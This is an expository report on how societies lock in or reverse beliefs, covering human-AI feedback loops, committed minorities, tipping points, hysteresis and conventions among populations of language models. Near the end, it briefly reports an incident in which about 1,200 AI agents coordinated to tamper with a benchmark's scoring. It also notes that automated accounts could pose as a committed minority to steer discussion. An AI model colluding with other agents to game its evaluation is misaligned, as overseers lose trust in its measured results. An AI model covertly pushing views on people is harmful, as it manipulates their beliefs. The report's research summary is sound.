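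The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that people can improve their moral principles by trying them out in "experiments in living", and are more likely to correct a systematic bias when everyone affected helps to design and interpret the experiments. After slavery, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to try out systems of free labor, and freed people's disputes over the terms did much to shape what others understood by freedom. By contrast, Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, finds that abstract appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule were largely ineffective in the American campaign against slavery.

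Slavery also fits the four steps. Enslaved people knew what was wrong with it, and many of them said so. The obstacles were reaching people with power and getting them to accept what they heard.

Anderson's account still needs some standard for calling a view biased, and a slaveholder who thought that freed people's complaints didn't count would reject hers. Where facts can't settle a disagreement about values, perhaps the most one can ask is whether the people harmed by a value can object to it, be heard by those who hold it, and sometimes change those holders' minds. This is weaker than a test for error, because two societies could both pass it and keep different values indefinitely.

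### The cost of revising too easily

A society that gave up its beliefs at the slightest challenge would correct its errors very quickly, but it would also lose many true beliefs. Suppose it holds 100 settled beliefs, 5 of them false, and over ten years it corrects 80% of the false ones but replaces 10% of the true ones with falsehoods. It fixes 4 errors and makes 9 or 10 new ones, so it ends with 10 or 11 false beliefs, about twice as many as it started with. If it replaced only 2% of its true beliefs, it would end with about 3 false ones.

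Popper himself remarked that "complete openness would, of course, be self-defeating". The philosophers whom Levy discusses disagree about which objections experts must answer. Hrishikesh Joshi argues that experts must publicly answer even poor objections, because laypeople can't tell which ones are poor. Levy replies that laypeople can't tell a good answer from a bad one either, so public rebuttals wouldn't help them identify the poor objections. Experts may therefore ignore objections that are irrelevant, careless or made in bad faith. This saves them a lot of time, but they will sometimes miss a good objection because it looks like a bad one.

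The test therefore also requires that the society be much more likely to revise the belief if it is false than if it is true. A low chance of acceptance is not always a defect, since screening out mistakes may require it. The other steps can stay easy while acceptance remains demanding, so that anyone may report an odd result but nobody rewrites the textbooks until someone else has repeated it. Tjio and Levan similarly published their count of 46 in 1956 but declined to call it the human chromosome number until someone had checked it in another kind of cell.

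## Feedback between people and AI models

An AI model can repeat people's own beliefs back to them in what looks like outside advice. This is harder to spot than a hundred neighbors repeating Ana's report. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this feedback loop to find out when it would lock a whole population into a false belief.

### How a loop multiplies confidence

Suppose a town wants to know how deep the river is under its bridge. The model has N agents, here one AI and N − 1 residents, and each of them measures the depth once per round. The measurements contain random errors, but nobody's error depends on anyone else's. Each agent keeps a private estimate, which is the average of its own measurements, and gives it a weight that grows with their number. (Qiu and colleagues call this weight precision. It is easiest to count it in measurements.)

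Each agent also has an aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with what others report. The residents report their aggregate beliefs only to the AI, which combines them and tells everyone the result. Suppose Ana measured the river 4 times and got an average of 3 meters, while the AI reports 4 meters with a weight of 12. If she trusts the AI at 0.5, she counts its report as 6 measurements. Her new belief is (4 × 3 + 6 × 4) ÷ 10, or 3.6 meters, with a weight of 10.

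The trust matrix, W, lists how much each agent trusts every other. A value of 0 means one agent ignores another, and 1 means it takes the other's stated confidence at face value. Only two of these numbers matter in this version, the AI's trust in each resident (λ₁) and each resident's trust in the AI (λ₂). If p lists everyone's private weights and q lists their aggregate weights, each round updates q as q(new) = p + W × q(old).

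This formula counts some evidence twice. Ana treats the AI's report as independent of her own, although the AI partly learned it from her. Suppose she measures the river once, she and the AI trust each other fully, and the AI's only information comes from her. The AI returns her figure, she counts it as a second measurement, and she reports the doubled weight. As this repeats, she gains the confidence of three measurements, then four, although she has made only one. She can't subtract her own contribution, because she sees only the AI's combined belief.

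If the AI's report carries one unit of excess weight, each of the N − 1 residents adds λ₂ excess units to their own belief. The AI then adds λ₁ times that amount from each resident, so the excess returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is below 1, the excess shrinks each round and beliefs converge on the true depth. If it is above 1, the excess grows exponentially. Private measurements arrive only one at a time, too slowly to correct it, so beliefs settle on a wrong value. At exactly 1, beliefs still approach the truth, but everyone becomes overconfident.

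With 100 residents and one AI, N is 101, and trust of 0.1 in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is the borderline case, so the town would still lock in a false belief if each side discounted the other's confidence almost tenfold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, which can keep a large population from being far over the threshold. The AI may also give each resident less weight as the group grows. If it averages the residents' beliefs instead of adding up their weights, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's reports more weight than the AI claims for them, however many people there are. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate λ₁ or λ₂ for any real system.

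Their main theorem also contains a slip. In the printed version, the private estimate fails to reach the truth when feedback is strong. That can't be right, because the private estimate is an average of independent, unbiased measurements, which converges on the truth whatever the AI says. The proof in their appendix instead tracks the error of the aggregate belief, and the theorem holds if it is read as a claim about that belief. So each resident of a locked-in town keeps believing a wrong depth even as the average of the measurements in their notebook approaches the true one.

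### If trust later falls

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but they do not work out what happens if trust drops after a false belief has set in. This report calculates the answer from their equations, so the figures that follow do not appear in their paper.

Suppose the AI trusts each of 100 residents at 0.011 and each resident trusts the AI at 1.1, so that (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.21. Information takes two rounds to travel from the AI to the residents and back, so false weight grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, or about 13,800-fold in 100 rounds. By then the 101 agents have made a total of 10,100 measurements, but each is as confident as if it had made 1.5 million.

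The error is fairly small. If a single measurement is typically off by 50 centimeters, the town's belief settles about 5 centimeters from the true depth, but everyone is as confident as they would be if it were within half a millimeter. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees unjustified certainty but not a large error. Stronger feedback would produce larger errors, because the belief would settle closer to the first few measurements.

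If trust falls to 0.009 and 0.9, the product drops to 0.81. The inherited weight then shrinks by a tenth each round, so undoing the 13,800-fold growth takes about 90 rounds, during which the residents keep measuring.

| Rounds after trust falls | Share of each belief that still rests on the inherited estimate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 98% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 70 | 37% |
| 90 | 6% |

This lock-in is therefore soft, as long as private evidence continues and trust falls. But someone who checked after 30 rounds would see almost no movement and might conclude that lowering trust had failed.

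The result is different if nobody measures any more and the notebooks are lost, so that no private evidence remains. Lower trust then reduces the weight of the false estimate without changing the estimate itself. After 90 rounds, the town's confidence would have dropped from the equivalent of 1.5 million measurements to about 115, but it would still believe in the same wrong depth. If people had stopped measuring but kept their notebooks, the old measurements would pull their beliefs most of the way back, with about 10% of the weight still on the inherited estimate after 90 rounds. In this case, good records can determine whether lock-in is soft or hard.

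Nothing in the model would make trust fall. A resident whose 100 measurements average 3 meters never asks why the AI is certain of a different figure. A real person might, particularly if the gap were large. The lack of any way for trust to fall is probably the model's least realistic feature. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't derive from people, as forces that work against lock-in.

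### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted, on four topics from a Reddit forum for debating opinions. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw what the group believed and gave its view, and the simulated people then revised theirs. A second model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions started out spread across the scale and ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9.

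The instructions partly explain this result. They said that the authority had expertise, assigned the simulated people a level of trust in it, and forbade them to call the issue complex. They also required the authority to choose one of the beliefs already in the group. The group received no outside evidence, so the simulation resembles the town without notebooks. It shows that a loop can push opinions to an extreme when people defer to a source that draws on their own views, but it doesn't test whether actual users defer that much.

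Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from actual use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, such as "climate change", and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on neighboring branches. They counted diversity as high when two randomly chosen concepts were usually far apart on the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion.

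Qiu and colleagues first asked whether diversity fell over time. It fell among GPT-4 users, but the diversity of value-related concepts rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. Some workloads may have moved from one model to the other, although the researchers doubt that this explains the difference for value-related concepts.

They then looked for kinks, or sudden changes in the slope of the trend, on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on conversation change gradually, so a kink on exactly that date suggests that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. On other measures, the results for the third switch were weaker, and one showed an upward turn. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only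 two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure fell just short of significance.

In a further exploratory analysis, diversity fell with use among heavy users and rose among light ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is partly self-selection, since people who find the answers dull or unhelpful may leave, and partly that new users find more uses for a chatbot over time.

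Qiu and colleagues call the findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new version differs from the old one in skill and style as well as in the human data behind it, so a kink can't isolate the effect of learning from users. What people type is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Someone who starts using ChatGPT mainly to draft sermons will mention fewer concepts without changing their mind. AI companies could settle much of this with randomized trials on their own users, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

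### Updating speed and the number of AIs

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the town keeps collecting evidence. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, each person makes one observation at the start and then learns only from other people and an AI. The best possible final belief is the plain average of these observations. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief everyone eventually agrees on.

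Acemoglu and colleagues start from the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. Even without AI, this tends to give well-connected people too much influence. They then add an AI that computes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, using fixed training weights. Its next output is ρ times its previous output plus (1 − ρ) times the current average, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person mixes the AI's output with what they hear from other people, and the weight they give the AI measures their reliance on it.

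The main result concerns a population split into a majority and a minority, each of which listens mostly to its own members. The goal is to find training weights that would shrink the learning gap across a range of segregation levels and for every pattern of reliance on the AI, since developers won't know either precisely. When the groups are segregated enough, there is a threshold in the AI's updating speed above which essentially no choice of weights works in all these cases, and below which a range of weights does.

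An example using their formula shows why. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, people are five times as likely to be linked within their group as across groups, and the training weights match the groups' sizes. The majority made two thirds of the observations, so it should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. In the table, the fast AI keeps 10% of its previous output each round and the slow AI keeps 90%.

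| Reliance on the AI | Majority's influence without AI | With a fast AI | With a slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 76% | 72% | 69% |
| 1% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 76% | 81% | 74% |

Either version of the AI helps when both groups rely on it equally, but the fast AI makes matters worse than having none when mainly the minority relies on it. Members of the majority keep listening to one another, the AI takes in the view that results, and members of the minority adopt that view in place of what they saw. The slow AI does better because it keeps much of its first output, which it drew from people's original observations before they had influenced one another.

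Its slowness would be a disadvantage if the river's depth were changing or someone made a better measurement. The model includes neither possibility, so it supports preserving early, independent evidence more clearly than it supports updating AI models less often.

Correcting the training weights is also difficult. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, weighting the data heavily enough toward the majority (above 80% when the majority is twice the minority's size) always widens the gap, and more so as segregation increases. Favoring the minority can help when segregation is moderate and people rely on the AI only a little. When segregation is low, it overcorrects, and when segregation is high, the groups have too little contact for the majority's observations to balance the minority's.

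Acemoglu and colleagues next replace the single AI with two local ones. Suppose people in a port know about tides and people in a farming village know about soil. One AI learns about tides from the port and the other learns about soil from the village, and each has more influence on the community it learns from. Beliefs on both subjects then end up closer to the truth than they would with no AI. Replacing the pair with one global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one subject, because the global AI applies the same training weights to both. Giving the port more weight improves the AI's answers about tides but worsens its answers about soil.

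This result assumes that the global AI cannot give sailors more weight on tides and farmers more weight on soil. A language model might learn to do this from context, at least partly. The local AIs also have a great advantage because someone has already chosen which community each one learns from. On disputed questions, people often disagree about who the experts are, and a local AI trained on the wrong community would spread that community's mistakes.

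In both models, people's opinions can end up far from what they first observed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who hold on to their initial opinions to some degree, and compares a network where 60% of users let a biased AI transform their posts with one where nobody does. The long-run average opinion always moves toward the AI's bias, but it moves less when people are more stubborn. The shift is largest when opinion is almost evenly divided and the AI favors the smaller side.

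### Experiments with people

Real people may not update as these equations assume. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested most of a feedback loop on people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers gave that response 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people then saw the program's answer after giving their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from about 50% to 61% by the last block of trials.

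When the second stage used people instead of a program, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. Much of this difference came from who participants thought they were disagreeing with, since those who were told that human answers came from an AI changed their minds 32% of the time.

The program exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias, it reproduced that bias, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every set of faces sad. Feedback might therefore do the most damage on questions that people answer inconsistently, which are also the questions where a society has the most trouble checking its answers. However, the program was a small image classifier, and a language model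 trained on a vast range of text may behave differently.

The same research gives some grounds for optimism, because an accurate algorithm made participants' own judgments more accurate in a separate task, judging the direction of moving dots. A biased algorithm made their judgments more biased, and they underestimated its influence. The experiments did not test whether the feedback continues when the program is retrained on responses from the people it has influenced.

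People can keep an AI's biases after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants diagnose a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a sample. An AI that made systematic mistakes helped with the first 60 samples, and participants then judged 25 more alone. In earlier work, they had found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after its help ended, even though the task was easy. In the new experiments, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced this carryover more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who got both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

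Twenty-five samples take only a few minutes, but moral judgments may stay changed for longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations made people's judgments either stricter or more lenient, and the shifts grew over at least two weeks. In the river model, inherited weight starts to shrink as soon as trust falls far enough. If influence on real people keeps growing for a while after a conversation ends, recovery could take longer than the model implies.

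People can learn to discount bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants adjusted to the quality of an AI model's advice when they received feedback. Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model leaves out this adjustment, which would lower λ₂. Such feedback requires someone to know the right answer, and finding it may take decades for a question such as whether population decline is good. The study offered no payment for accuracy and measured beliefs immediately after the conversations, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary life.

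Chatbots can also disagree with their users. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which a chatbot that consistently opposed their arguments shifted their opinions more than one that agreed. Developers could use this effect to keep people open to revising their views, or to push everyone toward the same view.

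It is still unclear whether a mixed population of people and AI agents keeps its variety of views. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants on a five-by-five grid and asked whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At each position, a person or an AI agent read the neighboring statements, chose one and rewrote it for the next participant. AI agents in the mixed grid therefore read human statements influenced by earlier AI output, so feedback occurred without any retraining. After eight rounds, polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, was 0.45 among people alone, 0.36 on average among AI agents alone and 0.20 in the mixed grid.

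Low polarization can mean that one side has disappeared, since that lowers the variance. In the mixed grid, the view that red meat does not cause these diseases vanished. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed grids only once each, on a single question, and call the results preliminary. They also asked participants to choose what the group would agree with, which encourages convergence. When they asked AI-only groups for their own opinions instead, final polarization was 0.57.

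Experiments with stories suggest the opposite. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups of AI agents produced less diverse stories as they revised one another's work, while mixed groups of people and AI agents better balanced diversity and creativity. A story has no right answer and nobody had to agree on one, so people could keep adding their own ideas.

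## Committed minorities, tipping points and hysteresis

Once a view has disappeared from a population, someone must reintroduce it before anyone else can reconsider it, but a few people may do so without changing other people's minds. A committed minority is a group that keeps advocating its view and does not yield to the majority. Researchers have studied how large such a group must be to overturn a settled consensus and whether the change lasts after the group has gone.

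### The naming game

Much of this research uses the naming game, a model of how people can agree on a word with nobody in charge. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) gives the example of "spam", which many people came to agree on as the word for junk email. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) applied a two-word version of the model to opinions.

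In their version, everyone holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, one randomly chosen person speaks to another, and a speaker who holds both opinions voices one of them at random. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that opinion. If not, the listener adds it to the opinion they have.

Suppose everyone in a town holds only B. Nobody can voice A, so the town is in an absorbing state, where the consensus lasts forever. Xie and colleagues then made a small share of the people committed to A, meaning they always voice it and never change their minds.

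A resident who hears A from a committed person now holds both A and B. If A comes up again in the resident's next conversation, the resident drops B. But if nearly everyone else still voices B, B will probably come up instead, and the resident drops A. A few committed people therefore lose their converts almost at once. With more committed people, some residents hear A twice in a row and start voicing it themselves, which makes others more likely to hear it twice too.

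In a very large population, the tipping point is a committed share of about 9.8%. A committed share of 5% has little effect. In the solution to Xie and colleagues' equations for that share, about 89% of the population still holds only B, 6% holds both opinions, and the committed group has fully won over less than 1%. The share holding only B is still 65% just below the tipping point and falls to zero just above it.

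Above the tipping point, the time a committed minority needs to convert everyone grows with the logarithm of the population, so a city of a million needs only about twice as long as a town of a thousand. Below the tipping point, the minority still converts everyone eventually, through a long enough run of chance conversations that go its way. But the wait grows exponentially with the population, because such a run becomes much less likely as more people are involved.

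Xie and colleagues' formula shows how the wait grows with group size but not how long it is, so the starting figure in this example is invented. If a group of 100 people took 100 rounds of conversation to change its mind, a group of 200 would take 10,000 rounds, and a town of 1,000 would take 10²⁰. At one round a day, that is about 20 million times the age of the universe. The consensus is reversible in principle, but the wait is so long that it counts as a hard lock-in on any timescale that people care about.

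This also means the same share of dissenters could change the shared belief of a village but never that of a country. If AI models or anything else merged many small communities into one large one, the shared belief would become harder to change, even with the same proportion of dissenters. The calculation assumes that anyone can talk to anyone, but Xie and colleagues found similar behavior in simulated networks where people had only a few contacts.

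### An experiment with people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people, recruited online and divided into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both partners earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only what they and their partner had typed, didn't know the size of their group, and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

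Every group soon settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then introduced confederates who always used a different one. In each of five pairs of groups, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of the other. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. The larger minorities each won over most of the other participants. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

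Ten groups are enough to show that a tipping point exists, but not to show where it lies in other settings. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. Their model predicts a higher threshold for people who remember more past rounds. Participants behaved as if they remembered about 9 to 13 rounds, which may partly explain why the threshold was so much higher than in the naming game, where hearing an opinion twice in a row can be enough to make someone adopt it. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues later showed in experiments that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

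A name for a face is also very different from a sincere belief, because it can't be true or false and participants had no reason to prefer one name except that their partners might use it. Someone convinced that a medicine is dangerous has a reason to keep saying so even when everyone disagrees. The experiment also recorded only what people typed, not what they privately believed.

These differences suggest that sincere beliefs would be harder to overturn. However, arguments and evidence can make them easier to overturn, and the confederates had only repetition. Tjio and Levan were only two people, but they overturned the accepted number of human chromosomes because other biologists could look at the cells for themselves. A figure such as 25% is therefore most relevant to questions where people mainly want to match one another, or where nobody can check the answer.

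### Why a change can outlast its cause

In the naming game, the committed group never gives up. Real campaigns end, but their effects may last, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model helps to explain why. Granovetter assumed that each person joins an action, such as a riot, once enough others have joined. In its usual form, the model tends to predict that either nobody or everybody takes part. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by dividing the population into people who will certainly act, people who never will, and contingent people who act if enough others do.

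If R people are acting now, the number acting at the next step is A + C × F(R). Here A is the number of people certain to act, C is the number of contingent people, and F(R) is the share of contingent people for whom R is enough.

Suppose the 100 residents of a town are each deciding whether to say publicly that its bridge is unsafe. Twenty-five of them will say so as long as at least 30 residents are saying it. The number who will say so regardless of how many others do first rises from 0 to 30 and then falls.

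| Certain speakers | Total speaking as the number rises | Total speaking as it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 29 | 29 | 54 |
| 30 | 55 | 55 |

On a graph with certain speakers along the bottom and total speakers up the side, these results form two parallel branches. The lower branch runs from zero to 29 certain speakers, where one more moves the town to the upper branch. The upper branch extends left until only 5 certain speakers remain, and then the town drops back down. Between 5 and 29, either total is stable, and which one the town has depends only on its history. This is hysteresis, the property that undoing a change takes more than removing what caused it. Thirty certain speakers started the public outcry, but it would continue even if 20 of them went home.

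Real people have different thresholds and mostly watch those they know. Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a network in which 56% of people were willing to act, some unconditionally and the rest only if enough of their neighbors were acting. When the conditional group needed to see more than a fifth of their neighbors acting, about 5% of the population acting unconditionally was enough for nearly everyone who was willing to join. When they needed to see more than half, no cascade occurred. The model covers only public behavior, so it doesn't distinguish people who hide their dissent from people who have none.

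*Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) describes a more extreme case. In its model, which uses the rules of Centola and colleagues' model, people remember a fixed number of the opinions they have heard most recently and voice the most common one. If a committed minority is large enough, everyone eventually adopts its opinion and keeps it even if the minority then shrinks, because no one is left to argue for the old one. On the graph, the upper branch would extend to zero.

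*Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (Wyse and Foxall, 2024) gives a mathematical model of a population with a committed minority. Let c be the committed share of the population and r the share of everything people hear that favors the minority's opinion. The population is in a steady state when r = c + (1 − c) × Φ(r), where Φ(r) is the chance that most of an uncommitted person's memories favor that opinion.

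For people with three memories, Φ(r) is 3r² − 2r³, and the tipping point is one ninth, or about 11%. If 5% are committed, their opinion makes up 6% of what people hear, and its share would have to pass 44% by some other means before it could take over. After a takeover, its share is 100% and can stay there under the equation even if c falls to zero. The tipping point rises to about 31% for 25 memories and approaches 50% as memory grows without limit, so longer memories make it harder for a committed minority to displace a population's current opinion, even a false one.

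Wyse and Foxall leave open whether the change would be reversible if the old opinion had committed supporters too. Adding such a group to their equation for three memories suggests that it would be, provided the group is large enough. If 12% of people never give up the old opinion, a campaign by another 20% still succeeds, and the new opinion rises to 82% of what people hear. But once the campaigners disband and behave like everybody else, the old opinion gradually wins everyone back. If only 10% had held out, the new opinion would instead settle at 83%. The threshold is again one ninth of the population. A smaller group keeps the old opinion in circulation but would need recruits or new evidence to restore it.

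### Belief traps

In these models, people repeat what they hear without judging it. Real people also interpret evidence in light of what they already believe, and *Belief traps* (Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues, 2022) argues that this can produce hysteresis within a single mind. In its model, a belief becomes stronger as the evidence for it seems stronger, and confirmation bias makes the evidence seem stronger to someone who already holds the belief.

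Their diagram plots strength of belief against objective evidence. The upper branch is belief and the lower branch is disbelief, and both are stable over a wide middle range of evidence. Two people who have seen identical evidence can therefore hold opposite beliefs because they started on different branches. As the evidence turns against a believer, the belief barely weakens until the evidence reaches a tipping point, where the belief collapses. To restore it, the evidence would have to swing back well past that point.

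The middle range is wider for people with a stronger confirmation bias and for those who think in black and white. If both tendencies are weak enough, the trap disappears and belief follows the evidence smoothly. Other people can deepen the trap, because disagreeing with friends brings social penalties that grow as more of them share the belief.

Scheffer and colleagues list sustained exposure to counterevidence among the things that can destabilize a rigid belief, especially if the evidence comes from a source the person trusts. This works even on some conspiracy theories. A single exposure is often not enough. In one study they cite, a large review that found no significant nutritional advantage in organic food did not change the opinions of readers who favored it.

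Scheffer and colleagues also recommend what they call organized rational override, a deliberate procedure that corrects people's intuitive reactions. Cognitive behavioral therapy does this for patients with pathological beliefs, and institutional controls on discrimination do it for racial bias. Reducing stress may also help, since they link stress to black-and-white thinking. They suggest that measures against poverty and poor education might prevent rigid beliefs more effectively than anything else, but this is a conjecture based on an illustrative diagram that they did not fit to data.

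If Scheffer and colleagues are right about the shape of the curve, a belief that hasn't changed after years of counterevidence is not necessarily in hard lock-in. It may have lost most of its resilience without any outward sign. Near the tipping point, they argue, a conversation with one nonbelieving friend could be enough to end it.

### Populations of language models

AI agents increasingly work in groups and can develop conventions of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played the naming game, usually in groups of 24 copies of one model. Each agent received a record of its last few interactions and chose a letter, gaining 100 points if it matched its partner and losing 50 otherwise. Although the instructions did not mention that the agents belonged to a population, every group settled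 on a shared letter.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24, a majority), depending on the model and the letter. One population abandoned its convention without any committed agents.

The range was so wide because the groups had preferences that their members did not show when tested alone. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, chose Q and M about equally often when they had no history. After one sequence of two mismatches, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the mirror-image sequence they chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulate as agents interact, until the group strongly favors M.

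Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models were reproducing what they had learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the collective preferences differ between models and are hard to attribute to memorized text. The objection is stronger for convergence than for these preferences, because a model might have learned from text about the naming game that players converge, but it's hard to see how such text would make it prefer M to Q.

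Later experiments found even sharper asymmetries. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured thresholds for every pair in several sets of conventions. In populations running on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but changing it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the change in one direction happened spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could reverse it. A convention's stability therefore depends partly on which convention would replace it. Flint and colleagues also found that a population that resists a direct change can, in rare cases, reach the same result through an intermediate convention.

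In many of their simulations, the committed agents could stop once the change had enough momentum, and the rest of the population completed it. This agrees with Wyse and colleagues' finding that a change can outlast the minority behind it. But stopping too soon risked letting a third convention that nobody was promoting take over, which happened in 3% to 13% of cases.

The position of the committed agents matters as much as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few hubs had far more connections than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. If human societies are similar, dissenters whom the majority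 has pushed to the margins would have to be more than ten times as numerous as dissenters at the center to overturn a convention.

All these experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, and each population consisted of copies of one model choosing between arbitrary or equally rewarded words. The experiments do not show how today's models would treat a claim they could check. But groups of agents already coordinate outside such games. Passaro and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and worked together to tamper with the scoring of the benchmark they were taking.

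AI agents could also pose as a committed minority among people. Centola and colleagues point to the 50 Cent Party, groups that reportedly received incentives from the Chinese government to join social media discussions anonymously and steer them away from grievances. A government has to recruit and reward human participants, but an automated account can repeat one view indefinitely without being persuaded out of it, which is what commitment means in the models. In a discussion group of 24, six such accounts would make up 25%.

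Centola and colleagues' result doesn't show that six accounts could change what the other 18 members of a discussion group believe. Their participants earned money by matching strangers' choices, whereas members of a discussion group can ignore an account, ask for its evidence or leave. Flint and colleagues say it is an open question how mixed populations of people and AI agents behave. Automated accounts might be better at changing what people think others believe, and therefore what they are willing to say.

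### What reversal requires

A society can reverse a settled belief by its own means only if somebody holds the alternative. In Wyse and colleagues' model, somebody must have held it all along, because people get opinions only from other people. Outside the model, old records or new evidence can also revive a lost view, but they can't replace the minority's numbers, because one reader who rediscovers a forgotten argument starts with a committed share close to zero.

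A committed minority also needs contact with the majority. In Gooen's story, people each rely on an AI agent that matches their politics. Every view has plenty of committed supporters, but they rarely reach anyone they could persuade. Passaro and colleagues' results suggest that a few connections to widely heard people help a minority more than a large number of members at the edge of the network. If many people get their information from the same few AI models, those models may become the best-connected hubs, and a view they omit would have to spread without them.

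Finally, the minority has to persist, and the models differ on how much persistence achieves by itself. In Scheffer and colleagues' model, repeated counterevidence accumulates and may eventually change a believer's mind. In the naming game it does not accumulate, so a minority that stays at 5% of a large population could repeat itself for centuries with no lasting effect. To succeed, it has to use that time to recruit more people who will not give up.

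## Hidden private dissent and sudden reversals

A committed minority may have far more support than it knows of, because people who agree with it may be keeping quiet. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. He argues that it can make a consensus look permanent until the moment it collapses, and that if people hide their objections for long enough, later generations may stop having them.

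### Private and public preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, describes a country in which one party governs and another wants to replace it. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they express to others. Both run from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. Kuran assumes nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people choose a side in public by weighing how others will treat them against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think.

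For example, suppose a person who takes a side earns points equal to the share of the public on that side, plus one point minus the distance between what they say and what they think. Eva's private preference is 0.8 on a scale from 0 (government) to 1 (opposition). When 10% of the public openly opposes the government, she would get 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 points for joining them and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 points for supporting the government, so she supports it. When open opposition reaches 20%, both choices earn her 1 point. That share is her revolutionary threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which she is willing to join.

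If the government now halves the points it offers its supporters, Eva gets 0.8 points for dissenting alone and 0.7 for staying loyal. Her opinion of the government hasn't changed, but she will now dissent even if no one else does. Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for some civilians shortly before the 1979 revolution.

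In Kuran's model, growing anger can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one, because even people who hate the government may be unwilling to go first. He cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between collective violence and popular discontent.

### Ten people and a bad day

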